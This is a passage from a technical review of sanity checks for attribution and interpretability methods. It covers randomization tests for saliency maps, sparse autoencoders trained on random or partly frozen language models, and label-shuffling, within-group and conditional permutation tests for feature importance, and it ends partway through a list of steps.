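Cascading randomization starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* why this limits how much a faithful map can change. They write the network as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ stands for the trained lower layers and g for the randomized upper ones. If φ does not respond to a pixel, g cannot either, whatever the weights of g are. A faithful method must therefore give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomization.

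One experiment used VGG-16, an image classifier, keeping its layers up to the twelfth and randomizing the rest. The attribution method was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of each earlier layer in proportion to their contributions. A lake surface and an area of grass had low attribution scores both before and after randomization, while the outline of a fish and the features of a face remained prominent.

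Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of ResNet-34, a network with many skip connections, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated with the original scores. Because the network's output had not changed completely, a faithful attribution map should not have changed completely either.

Retained features explain why maps may resemble the original partway through the cascade, but this argument is weaker at the end, when φ is random too. Guided Backpropagation maps on Inception v3 stayed almost the same even then, which retained features cannot explain. The final comparison is therefore easier to interpret than the earlier ones, although the image and the architecture can still produce similar maps.

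### Noise that looks like sensitivity

Low similarity after randomization is just as ambiguous as high similarity. Binder and colleagues point to the formula for SSIM. For a patch at the same place in maps A and B, it is

SSIM = [(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is the average of a patch, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ small constants. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the second factor is close to zero. A program that ignores the network and returns fresh random noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect result. The 2018 paper's own comparison with noise confirms this, since the average SSIM between a gradient map and a random map was 0.0003.

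Gradient maps of deep networks often look like noise, because the gradient can change abruptly between neighboring inputs. They may therefore do well on the randomization test partly because of this noise. Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the gradient on this test, but better on one that blurs the highlighted parts of an image and measures the effect on the prediction. They object to ranking methods by how far the similarity falls after randomization, not to the idea that a good explanation should depend on the weights.

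The result also depends on how the analyst prepares the maps. Integrated Gradients seems to fail when the analyst discards the signs of the scores and to pass when the analyst keeps them. Rescaling each map by its smallest and largest values can also cause problems, because a single extreme pixel can squeeze all the others into a narrow range. Binder and colleagues instead divide a map by the square root of its average squared score, which uses every pixel. The choice of rescaling affects SSIM but not rank correlation, since rescaling leaves the order of the pixels unchanged.

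### Repaired versions of the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two replacements for the model parameter randomization test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, removes some of the noise from the maps before comparing them. The analyst makes N slightly noisy copies of an image, averages their maps separately for the original and randomized networks, and compares the two averages. The analyst also randomizes the layers from the input upward, so that no trained lower layers remain to pass on their features.

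Hedström and colleagues recommend 50 copies because the results changed little beyond that. Smoothing made the gradient-based methods look less sensitive to the weights but barely affected Guided Backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore accounts for some of the difference between methods, but not most of it.

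Efficient MPRT does not compare maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more disordered the map becomes when all the weights are random:

score = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the original map, ê is the map for the random network, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of a map's pixel attributions. Entropy is low when most attributions fall into a few bins and high when they are spread evenly. For example, if 70 percent of the original attributions are in one bin and 10 percent are in each of three others, the entropy is 0.94. If randomization spreads them evenly over the four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39, and the score is 0.47. A program that returns fresh noise gets a score near zero because its maps have about the same entropy for both networks.

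The new score changed the ranking of the methods considerably. Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad, and no method was best for all networks and datasets. Every method's explanations changed to some extent when the weights were randomized, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods pass a yes-or-no test of sensitivity to the weights.

Efficient MPRT can miss a change in where a map's highlights are, because it uses a histogram that records how many pixels have each attribution value but not their positions. A map whose highlight moves from a dog to the sofa behind it can therefore score zero. The result also depends on the number of bins. Some attribution methods occasionally scored below random noise, which would mean that their maps became no less orderly, and perhaps more so, when the network was fully randomized.

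Hedström and colleagues checked whether the repaired tests were more reliable by measuring how stable each test's scores and rankings were under small disturbances, and whether they responded to large ones. They combined the results into a number from 0 to 1. One of the two repaired tests had the highest average in all 16 combinations of network, dataset and attribution methods. But the averages for the three tests ranged only from 0.52 to 0.74, and many of the differences were within the variation between runs. The repairs are an improvement, but none of the three tests is reliable enough to rank methods by small differences.

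### Different paths, similar maps

A saliency map sums the attribution that reaches each pixel from the output, and different paths through the network can give the same sum. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) therefore compares the paths themselves. It treats methods such as the gradient and LRP as rules that send attribution backward from unit to unit with certain probabilities. Each method then defines a probability distribution over paths, and the map shows only where the paths end and how much weight they carry.

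The paper measures the difference between two such distributions, Π_A and Π_B, by the Hellinger distance:

H = √(1 − Σ √(Π_A(path) · Π_B(path)))

The sum runs over all paths. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no path in common. Suppose two paths lead to the same pixel. The trained network sends 90 percent of the attribution along the first and 10 percent along the second, and the random network does the reverse. The sum is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the distance is about 0.63, even though the pixel receives the same total from both networks.

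Under cascading randomization, the distance rose sharply at the first random layer and then stayed near the level for completely random networks. Many maps changed much less. After full randomization, the maps from one form of LRP on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, still had a rank correlation of 0.454 (ignoring sign) with the originals. The same correlation was 0.341 for another form of LRP on VGG-16. The distance for an image also did not predict how similar its maps would be, with a correlation never stronger than 0.19.

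These results help explain why a map can fail the 2018 test even though the method uses the weights at every step: the information is lost when the paths are added up. Someone who sees only the heatmap still cannot tell the trained network from the randomized one, and the paper agrees that the map fails at that level. The path distance also has limited use for ranking methods, because it is already close to its final level after one layer. It also depends on a particular way of describing attribution as paths, and the paper acknowledges that others are possible.

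### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by whether its features look meaningful, so the comparison with a randomized model also applies here. The encoder determines which few features are active and how strongly, and the decoder rebuilds the network's activations by adding up those features' directions. Because there can be tens of thousands of features, researchers often use a language model to describe each one from passages that activate it. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active, and the accuracy of its predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

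Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- a copy with random weights throughout, drawn to match the average and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- a copy with the same kind of random weights but the trained embeddings;
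- the model as it was before training began;
- a control with trained weights but a fresh random vector every time a piece of text appeared, so that the same word never had a consistent representation.

Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each autoencoder by AUROC. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The difference between versions was clearer in the smallest models. This pattern suggests that a high score requires a consistent vector for each word, but not a trained network. Two earlier studies they cite found a clear advantage for trained networks. One used single-layer language models and the other networks trained on chess games, so the result may not hold for every model size or kind of data.

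The trained and randomized models had different kinds of features. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text. The entropy is zero for a feature that responds to a single token and about 2.1 for one that responds equally to eight. It rose in the later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the randomized ones. One feature of a randomized model was active on "Stark" in Starkville, in a company's name and in Tony Stark. Such a feature's activity is easy to predict, but the model did not have to learn anything to produce it. Only the trained models also had features that responded to many different tokens and still received accurate descriptions.

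Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve structure already in the input. If an input vector x is a combination of a few hidden features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the features' directions but leaves the same few features active. Their simulations suggest that random networks with nonlinear steps can also make activations sparser, and the researchers leave open which effect matters more in language models.

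The paper concludes that an average interpretability score cannot show whether a sparse autoencoder's feature reflects learned computation. It does not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

### Partly frozen autoencoders

Random weights can also go into the autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the language model trained and limits what the autoencoder can learn about it. In the frozen-decoder baseline, the features have random directions that never change. In the frozen-encoder baseline, random weights decide which inputs activate a feature, apart from a threshold that the autoencoder learns. The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

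The following averages are from three training runs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. Each autoencoder had 73,728 features, of which about 160 were active at a time.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Accuracy of a probe on one feature | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
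| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. For the probe, the researchers chose the feature that best separated examples of a concept from other texts, then tested how well it predicted the concept. The editing score measures whether changing some features can alter one fact without affecting others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. Interpretability was measured in a single run, in which the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

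The paper concludes that its baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but its significance tests support a weaker claim. The tests compare the trained autoencoders with five frozen versions in two designs and three layers, for 30 comparisons. The trained autoencoders were significantly better at reconstructing activations in all 30, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. However, one of the frozen versions had failed to train at all, with an explained variance of zero, so it was easy to outperform. The headline figures, on the other hand, favor the baselines because they use the best frozen version for each measure. The probing result comes from the frozen decoder and the editing result from the soft-frozen decoder, so no single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every measure.

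The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points, which leaves a lot of room for learning, although the paper describes the adjustments as vanishingly small. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to its starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Raising the limit to 0.95 reduced the editing score only to 0.681, but fixing the directions completely reduced it to about 0.55, so some learning of directions clearly helps editing.

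The probing result is more damaging because, even with completely random directions, the best single feature predicted a concept almost as accurately as the best feature of a trained autoencoder. The paper suggests this happens because some of the tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance. A high probing score for the best feature is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder learned that concept.

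An autoencoder can reconstruct data well while recovering almost none of the features that generated it. A separate experiment showed this by training four kinds of autoencoder on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. In the simplest version of the data, BatchTopK explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered only three features, while TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. When some features were much rarer than others, all four autoencoders explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 percent.

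### From a similarity score to a p-value

Adebayo and colleagues took their idea from statistical randomization tests, but their method gives a similarity score rather than a p-value. A score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the maps of different random networks are to one another. Random noise would score zero, but two unrelated networks may easily score 0.4 because they both received the same photograph.

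An analyst can test whether a trained network's map differs from those of random networks by repeating the randomization. The analyst generates maps from the trained network and B random networks, then computes each map's average similarity to the other B maps. If the trained network's map comes from the same distribution as the rest, the maps are exchangeable, and the p-value formula for random shuffles applies. Here the formula counts the random networks whose average similarity is less than or equal to the trained network's.

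Suppose we compare a trained network with 99 random networks. The trained network's map has an average similarity of 0.35 to the other maps, while the random networks' averages lie between 0.50 and 0.60. The trained network's average is the lowest of the 100, so the p-value is 1/100, and the effect size is a drop in similarity of about 0.2. If the trained network's average were instead 0.93 and the random networks' averages ranged from 0.92 to 0.94, there would be no evidence that training affected the map.

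This comparison also removes the unfair advantage of noise. A program that returns fresh noise has an average near zero for the trained network and all the random ones, so the trained network does not stand out. An edge detector gives identical maps for every network, so its p-value is 1. However, real but noisy maps may not stand out either. The analyst can smooth such maps first or use a test statistic that needs no pairs, such as the entropy in Efficient MPRT, and rank the trained network's value among all B + 1 values.

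Each random network is one independent draw from the null model, even if the analyst passes 50 photographs through it, so they should average over the photographs first and keep one number per network. It also helps to match the size of the random weights to that of the trained ones, as Heap and colleagues did.

The shuffled-label test requires several networks trained on the true labels and several trained on shuffled labels. Networks trained on the same true labels from different starting weights can produce different attribution maps, so a difference between one network of each kind may come from the starting weights rather than the labels. The analyst can compare the similarity of maps within each group to the similarity between groups, then repeat the comparison many times with networks randomly reassigned to the groups to obtain a null distribution.

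The autoencoder studies have few repetitions. Heap and colleagues used five random seeds, and only for the smallest model. Even if each seed supplied a new random network, comparing one trained network with five random ones could not give a p-value below 1/6. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* has three runs of each version, so a one-sided permutation test could not give a p-value below 0.05. Some of the paper's p-values are below 0.001, which is possible only because its t-tests assume that the scores are roughly normally distributed. Three runs are too few to check that assumption.

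## Shuffling labels and retraining to test importance scores

Adebayo and colleagues retrained a network on shuffled labels to see whether its attribution maps would change. The same kind of retraining can give every feature's importance score a p-value. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the model on the real data and compute an importance score for every feature.
2. Shuffle the outcome labels across the rows and leave the features alone.
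3. Train a new model on the shuffled labels with the same settings, and compute every score again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B retrained models.
5. Compare each feature's real score with its own B null scores, using the p-value formula for random shuffles.

The score can be a permutation importance, an average absolute SHAP value or an average gradient, as long as the analyst computes it the same way every time. The analyst can use the same B retrainings for all the features, because each retrained model yields a null score for each feature.

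### Why the model needs retraining

Shuffling the labels without retraining the model gives a useless null distribution. SHAP values and gradients depend only on the model and its inputs, so they would not change, and every p-value would be 1. Permutation importance uses the labels, but a model trained on the real labels predicts shuffled ones no better than chance, so its null scores would all lie near zero. On the training data, almost any feature the model uses would score higher than that, including one that correlates with the labels only by chance. Retraining applies the original training procedure to the shuffled labels, so the null scores include the importance that comes from overfitting.

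Any other step that used the labels should also be repeated for each shuffle. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity* (2026) tests a model's accuracy this way, with features from brain scans. For each of 200 shuffles, it repeats the tuning, the training and the evaluation on held-out patients, and keeps only the features and the division of patients into groups fixed. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. If an analyst instead tries 20 settings on the real labels and reuses the best one for the shuffled labels, the real model gets an advantage over the null models, which can make the p-value too small.

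### Why each feature needs its own null

A decision tree splits the data where doing so best separates the outcomes. A yes-or-no column offers one possible split, while a column with 100 distinct numbers offers 99. The best of 99 splits usually looks better than a single one, even when the outcome is noise.

Random forests, which combine many decision trees, tend to favor variables with many categories. To correct this bias, Altmann and colleagues (2010), in *Permutation importance*, repeatedly shuffle the outcome, retrain the forest each time, and use the p-value of each feature's original score as its corrected importance.

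In the loan-repayment example, suppose feature A records whether the borrower has ever missed a payment and feature B is the ZIP code. After 99 retrainings on shuffled labels, the results are:

| Feature | Real score | Null scores that reach it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: missed payment | 0.042 | 3 of 99 | (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04 |
| B: ZIP code | 0.050 | 30 of 99 | (30 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.31 |

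ZIP code (B) has the higher score but the weaker evidence, because a column with so many values often scores 0.050 on random labels. Pooling the two sets of null scores would hide this. At least 33 of the 198 pooled scores reach 0.042, so A's p-value would rise to 0.17 or more, and B's would be no larger than A's. A pooled null ranks the features in the same order as their scores, so it cannot correct a bias in that ranking.

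The p-value is a poor substitute for the importance score, because with 99 retrainings every strong feature gets the minimum of 0.01 and the ranking among them is lost. It is better to report both, along with the typical null score. An analyst can get smaller p-values from the same retrainings by fitting a curve to each feature's null scores. Degenhardt, Seifert and Szymczak (2017), in *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets*, describe Altmann's method as the parametric variant of the permutation approach because it fits such a curve. The p-values then depend on how accurate the curve is in its tail, where there are few null scores to check it against.

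### A gene column that scores high by chance

The bias was large enough to reverse the conclusion of a study of cancer vaccines. In *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*, González (2026) trained 12 types of model on 199 mutated protein fragments from 173 genes to predict which fragments from tumors provoke an immune response. The gene's name accounted for 68.7 to 81.7 percent of the total SHAP value in the five types that give each gene its own weight, but at most 3.7 percent in the tree-based models.

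Removing the gene column and retraining lowered the average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) only from 0.719 to 0.714. González then shuffled the gene names among the fragments, refitted the models and recomputed the SHAP values, five times for each model. In four of the five model types, the shuffled column's share of SHAP importance was between 0.96 and 1.02 times the real column's. In the fifth, a support vector machine, the real column's share was 1.45 times the shuffled column's, but González draws no conclusion from this because the shuffled runs varied implausibly little. Most genes occur only once, so a model can use a gene's weight to memorize a single fragment. This memorization counts toward the gene's SHAP importance because González computed the values on the training fragments.

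González calls this a shuffled-label control, but it shuffles gene names, not outcomes. Five shuffles are too few for a useful p-value, so the ratios are best read as estimates of how much of the score is noise.

The control did support another feature, the variant of the HLA molecule that displays the fragment to immune cells. In the tree-based models, its share of the attribution was 2.31 to 4.30 times as large as under shuffling. In linear discriminant analysis, the most accurate model by balanced accuracy, HLA's share was no larger than under shuffling. Yet removing HLA after the gene column lowered that model's balanced accuracy from 0.713 to 0.649. A useful feature can therefore fail the test, and HLA probably failed here because the gene column had received most of the attribution.

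### Shadow features

Shuffling a feature and retraining, as González did, leaves the other features' links to the outcome intact if the analyst shuffles one column at a time. *ShadowVIMP* describes an earlier method of this kind for random forests that compares a feature's score with its scores after repeated shuffling and retraining. However, every feature needs its own set of retrainings. Wu, Nakamichi and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Permutation Framework for Testing Model Variable Significance*, analyzed 50,281 genes in 337 brain samples. Retraining 99 times per gene would require almost five million models, whereas label shuffling would require 99.

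Wu and colleagues reduced the computation needed by training on small random subsets of the features. In simulations with 400 features, 20 of them real, their method still found nearly all the real ones when the correlation between features exceeded 0.6, while two other methods missed some. But their method tests whether a feature has any association with the outcome, while the other two test whether it adds information beyond the other features, which is harder to show when the features are correlated.

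*Feature Selection with the Boruta Package* (Kursa and Rudnicki, 2010) describes Boruta, a program that tests all the features together. Boruta adds a shuffled copy of every feature, called a shadow feature, and trains a random forest on the originals and the shadows. A real feature scores a hit if its importance exceeds that of the best shadow. Boruta then repeats this with new shadows, accepting features that do significantly better than the best shadow and permanently removing those that do significantly worse.

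On an ozone dataset, Boruta accepted nine of 12 features after 48 random forest runs. One rejected feature had scored higher than the best shadow feature in 12.5 percent of the runs, and two accepted features had failed to do so in about 8 percent, so a single run could have misclassified any of these three. On an artificial dataset with 500 features, 20 of them informative, Boruta accepted exactly 20.

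Comparing every feature with the highest-scoring shadow helps prevent Boruta from selecting noise features that score well only because they have many distinct values, since their shadows have the same advantage. But a yes-or-no feature must also outscore those shadows, so Boruta may reject a weak but real one that would pass a test against its own null distribution. Even so, Boruta had the highest power of the methods compared in simulations by Degenhardt and colleagues, including Altmann's.

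Repeated runs average out the randomness of the forests and the shuffles, but every run uses the same rows. If a useless feature happens to match the outcome in this sample, it will keep scoring higher than the shadow features, and more runs will only make Boruta more likely to label it important.

### A label-shuffling test for neural networks

*A Target Permutation Test for Statistical Significance of Feature Importance* (2025) applies label shuffling to neural networks and other differentiable models. Its test statistic for feature i is the average size of the gradient over the s rows of data:

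τᵢ = (1/s) Σ |∂ŷ/∂xᵢ|

where ŷ is the network's prediction. The test shuffles the outcome, trains a new network with identical settings and computes τ for every feature, as in the five steps above.

The paper first tried this on simulated data with five features, three of which affected the outcome. With 100 shuffles, the test identified all three, including one whose effect depended on its square, which logistic regression missed. A useless feature stayed nonsignificant even when its correlation with the three useful ones was 0.9. The test missed real effects when another feature dominated. If one feature had a coefficient of 1, the other two needed coefficients of about 0.14 to be significant.

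A well-calibrated test gives a useless feature every p-value from 0 to 1 equally often. In the paper, the useless features often had p-values near 1, which suggests that the null scores are too high. The paper instead suggests that these p-values show a stronger ability to identify significance.

A likely reason is that shuffling the outcome removes the effects of all the features at once. In one simulation, the outcome is 0.8X₁ + 0.6X₂ + 0.7X₃ plus noise, and the features and the noise each have a variance of 1. A linear model trained on the real outcomes leaves only the noise unexplained. After shuffling, the unexplained variance rises to 0.8² + 0.6² + 0.7² + 1 = 2.49, so the coefficient of a useless feature varies √2.49, or 1.58, times as widely as in the real fit. To get a p-value below 0.05, the feature's real coefficient must be at least about 3.1 standard errors from zero instead of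 1.96, which happens 0.2 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The test therefore rarely gives false positives here but is weak at detecting small effects, which fits the missed features in the simulation.

On 12 real datasets, the paper used 200 shuffles and a small network to select features, then trained larger models on the selected ones. With 12 of the 23 features in a home-equity credit dataset, all the models did at least as well as with the full set. On two other datasets, R-squared fell by about 0.02. (Equifax, a credit-reporting company, funded the work and employs two of the researchers.) These results show that the models didn't need many of the features. They are weaker evidence for the p-values, because removing an informative feature may not hurt a model if another feature carries the same information. The paper also omits the added one from the p-value formula, so it reports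 p-values of zero.

### Ten networks for 290,522 genetic variants

Retraining becomes impractical when the model is large and the threshold is strict. Yelmen, Alver and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits*, trained networks to distinguish 1,814 people with schizophrenia or related disorders from 7,325 others using 290,522 genetic variants. Dividing 0.05 by the number of variants gives a threshold of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. Reaching it by counting how often shuffled labels give a score at least as high as the real one would take about 5.8 million shuffles for each variant.

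Yelmen and colleagues trained ten networks on shuffled labels. They computed each variant's Integrated Gradients score, averaged over the patients, and pooled the scores from all the variants and networks. They then fitted a half-normal curve, the right half of a bell curve centered on zero, to the pooled scores and drew artificial null scores from it. For the real analysis, they also used ten networks with different random seeds, and multiplied each variant's average score by the share of networks in which it exceeded a high threshold. They computed the same quantity from the artificial scores, repeated this 100 times and compared each variant with the pooled results. With only ten extra networks, this gave 29 million null values, enough for p-values as low as about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

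The method assumes that all the variants share one null distribution. Yelmen and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore tests how extreme a variant is relative to the others, and that it can miss small effects. A shared null also cannot correct for variants that score high by chance, and the study's genotype coding gives a reason to expect some. Genotypes were coded as −1, 0 or 1, and Integrated Gradients multiplies by that number, so anyone with two different copies of a variant contributes zero to its score. For the same gradients, a variant at which half the patients have two different copies scores about half as much as one at which nearly everyone has two identical copies.

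Another assumption is that the null scores follow a half-normal curve. This curve fitted the upper tail approximately for Integrated Gradients but not for the two other attribution methods in the study. Even for Integrated Gradients, the null scores come from only ten networks, and scores from the same network are not independent.

Before combining the artificial scores, the researchers gave each network's highest artificial score to its highest-ranked variant, the second highest to the next, and so on. This preserves the agreement between networks that share training data and an architecture. However, the networks may also agree because a variant has a real effect, and the reordering includes that agreement in the null.

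The analysis found seven regions of the genome, only one of which had a p-value below 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. Earlier research had linked that region to bipolar disorder, which is genetically close to schizophrenia, so the finding is plausible. Two conventional methods found no significant variants in the same data, and their top candidates did not overlap with those of the networks. In simulations, the network method mostly produced fewer false positives than logistic regression, but it tended to find fewer of the true variants.

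### Variation between training runs

Yelmen and colleagues trained ten networks because random choices in training, such as the starting weights, can lead a single network to give an irrelevant variant a high score. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on the same data and changed only the random seed. The ranking was unstable for 23 percent of feature pairs, and the order of the worst pair was about as predictable as a coin toss.

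More precise attribution does not solve this. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compared five model seeds with five attribution-method seeds in four online courses. Changing the model's seed altered the scores much more than changing the attribution method's seed, which made almost no difference in two of the courses.

The label-shuffling test remains valid when training is random, because the null models vary in the same way as the real one, but the extra variation makes real effects harder to detect. Averaging the scores over several seeds helps, provided the analyst does the same for every shuffle. With ten seeds and 99 shuffles, the analyst has to train 1,000 models. Comparing a ten-seed average with single null models would require less training, but the null scores would be more spread out than the real score, so the p-value would not be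 valid.

Checking that scores are stable also doesn't replace comparing them with a null. *RoSHAP* (2026) resamples the data, refits the model many times and summarizes how large and how consistent each feature's scores are. This estimates the uncertainty in a score, but the resampled data keep the original columns, so a column with many values still has an advantage in scoring. A feature like González's gene column could score high in every run even if its importance is an artifact.

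### Shuffling within groups to keep confounders

A full shuffle also breaks the link between the labels and everything else in the data, including confounders. Suppose most patients in a Parkinson's study are old and most healthy volunteers are young. A model that predicts the disease from phone sensors may only detect that older people walk more slowly. It would still easily beat models trained on fully shuffled labels, because those labels are unrelated to age.

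To account for a confounder, the analyst can shuffle the labels only among people with the same value of the confounder. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) illustrates this with 16 people in two groups. Four of the seven people in the first group have the disease, as do two of the nine in the second. A full shuffle allows 8,008 labelings, while a restricted one keeps the number of patients in each group fixed and allows 35 × 36 = 1,260. The analyst shuffles the training and test labels separately, retrains the model and measures its performance. Recording each feature's importance after retraining gives null scores that include the confounder's contribution.

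In one of Chaibub Neto's simulations, with a strong confounder and a real disease effect, the restricted null centered near an AUROC of 0.9 instead of 0.5. The real model reached about 0.98 (p < 0.0001), so it had learned something beyond the confounder. In another simulation, the disease had no effect on the features. The model still reached about 0.75, well above 0.5, but the restricted null gave a p-value of 0.59.

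For covariance, the restricted shuffles also give an exact correction:

pCov(X, Y | C) = Cov(X, Y) − average of Cov(X, Y*)

The left side is the covariance between feature X and outcome Y after accounting for the confounder C, and Y* is the outcome after a restricted shuffle. If the observed covariance is 0.30 and the shuffles average 0.22, the confounder accounts for 0.22 of the observed covariance, and the left side is the remaining 0.08.

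The distance between the restricted and full nulls shows how much of the confounder the model has learned. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) bases a test on this distance. More shuffles make the restricted average more precise, so with enough of them any tiny shift would be significant. To prevent this, the paper computes the p-value using the number of test cases instead of the number of shuffles.

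Restricted shuffling requires the analyst to divide a continuous confounder, such as age, into groups. If one age band covers everyone over 60, the patients may still be older than the healthy volunteers. Shuffling within the band removes that difference, so some of the effect of age appears in the test as an effect of the disease. Narrower bands reduce the problem but contain fewer people, and shuffling changes nothing in a band where everyone has the same label. Combining confounders shrinks the groups further, since three age bands and two sexes make six groups. Chaibub Neto recommends trying several divisions, but none of them removes the influence of an unmeasured confounder.

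## Permuting or resampling feature values in a fixed model

Retraining on shuffled labels tests a training procedure, but analysts often want to know about one finished model, such as whether a bank's existing network relies on ZIP codes. Permutation importance addresses this without any training. The analyst shuffles one feature's values and runs the same model again. The feature's score is the rise in the model's loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the true outcomes.

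Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, use shuffling to test a feature's importance. They shuffle the feature many times on held-out data and count the shuffles with an average loss no higher than the original. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by the number of shuffles plus one. If the original loss is 0.50 and 99 shuffles all give losses between 0.55 and 0.60, the count is zero and the p-value is 1/100, or 0.01.

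The null hypothesis is that the feature is independent of the outcome and the other features taken together. Under this hypothesis, the original and shuffled data are exchangeable. The hypothesis can fail because the feature is related to the outcome or because it is related to other features, and the p-value does not show which. The test also detects only what the model uses. If the model ignores the feature, every shuffle gives the original loss and the p-value is 1.

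The claim being tested depends on what the analyst shuffles. For models of time series, such as readings from intensive care patients, Sood and Craven swap a stretch of readings between patients to test whether the model relies on it. They rearrange the readings within each patient to test whether their order matters.

### Shuffles that create impossible inputs

Suppose income and spending are standard normal features (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a correlation of 0.95. For a borrower with an income of 2, expected spending is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31. Shuffling may give this borrower a spending value of −1, which is more than nine such standard deviations below the expected value. In about half of the shuffled rows, spending is more than three such standard deviations from the value that income predicts, compared with 0.3 percent of real rows.

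The training data contain no borrowers like these, so the model has to extrapolate. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) argues that permutation importance gives a lot of weight to such predictions. For example, if a model includes sex and pregnancy status, and the data have equal numbers of men and women, shuffling either feature produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

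In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features each had a weight of 1, and the first two were strongly correlated. Permutation importance should have been equal for those five features in random forests and neural networks, but it ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Ordinary linear models kept the correct order because their predictions follow the same straight line outside the data.

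A smaller simulation shows how the error arises in a random forest. Two features were correlated, so the training points lay along a diagonal from low-low to high-high, and the outcome depended only on the first feature. A decision tree predicts the average outcome of the training points that fall in the same rectangular region. When a shuffle combines a high first value with a low second one, the training points in that region may come from either end of the diagonal. If they come from the low end, the prediction drops, and the second feature appears important even though it has no effect on the outcome. Neural networks fail differently. The predictions of 100 networks trained on such data varied much more away from the diagonal than near it.

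The objection is weaker when the goal is to describe the fixed model itself. The later version of the paper distinguishes estimating the true relationship from a "model audit", which only summarizes how a given model behaves. The earlier version, *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), called the methods flawed without making this distinction. If a broken sensor or a dishonest applicant could produce unusual combinations, the model's response to them is worth knowing, but it is still a poor guide to what the model does with ordinary inputs.

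Extrapolation can dominate the scores on real data too. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to 506 records of Boston-area house prices. Shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large lots, raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices was only 84, so the model did much worse on the shuffled data than it would have by always predicting the average price. When they restricted the shuffle to plausible values, ZN's importance fell to about 0.72, and ZN was no longer the top feature.

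### Resampling from the conditional distribution

Conditional resampling replaces a feature's value with a draw from its distribution given the other features. For the borrower with an income of 2, it draws spending from a normal distribution with mean 1.9 and standard deviation 0.31.

The method of Borgonovo and colleagues does this approximately. It converts each feature to a normal scale by rank, predicts one feature from the others, and shuffles only the prediction errors. If our borrower's predicted value is 1.9 and the error comes from a borrower who spent 0.4 less than predicted, our borrower gets 1.9 − 0.4 = 1.5. The method then converts the values back to their original scale. The new rows have the right distribution if the features are jointly normal on the normal scale.

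This also changes the null hypothesis. Conditional resampling tests whether the feature is independent of the outcome given the other features, or in other words, whether it adds any information they lack. The conditional randomization test, which Candès and colleagues introduced in 2018, works as follows:

1. Build a model of feature j given the other features, without using the outcome.
2. Train a predictor on the real data and compute a test statistic, such as the importance of feature j.
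3. Draw a new column for feature j from the conditional model and leave everything else alone.
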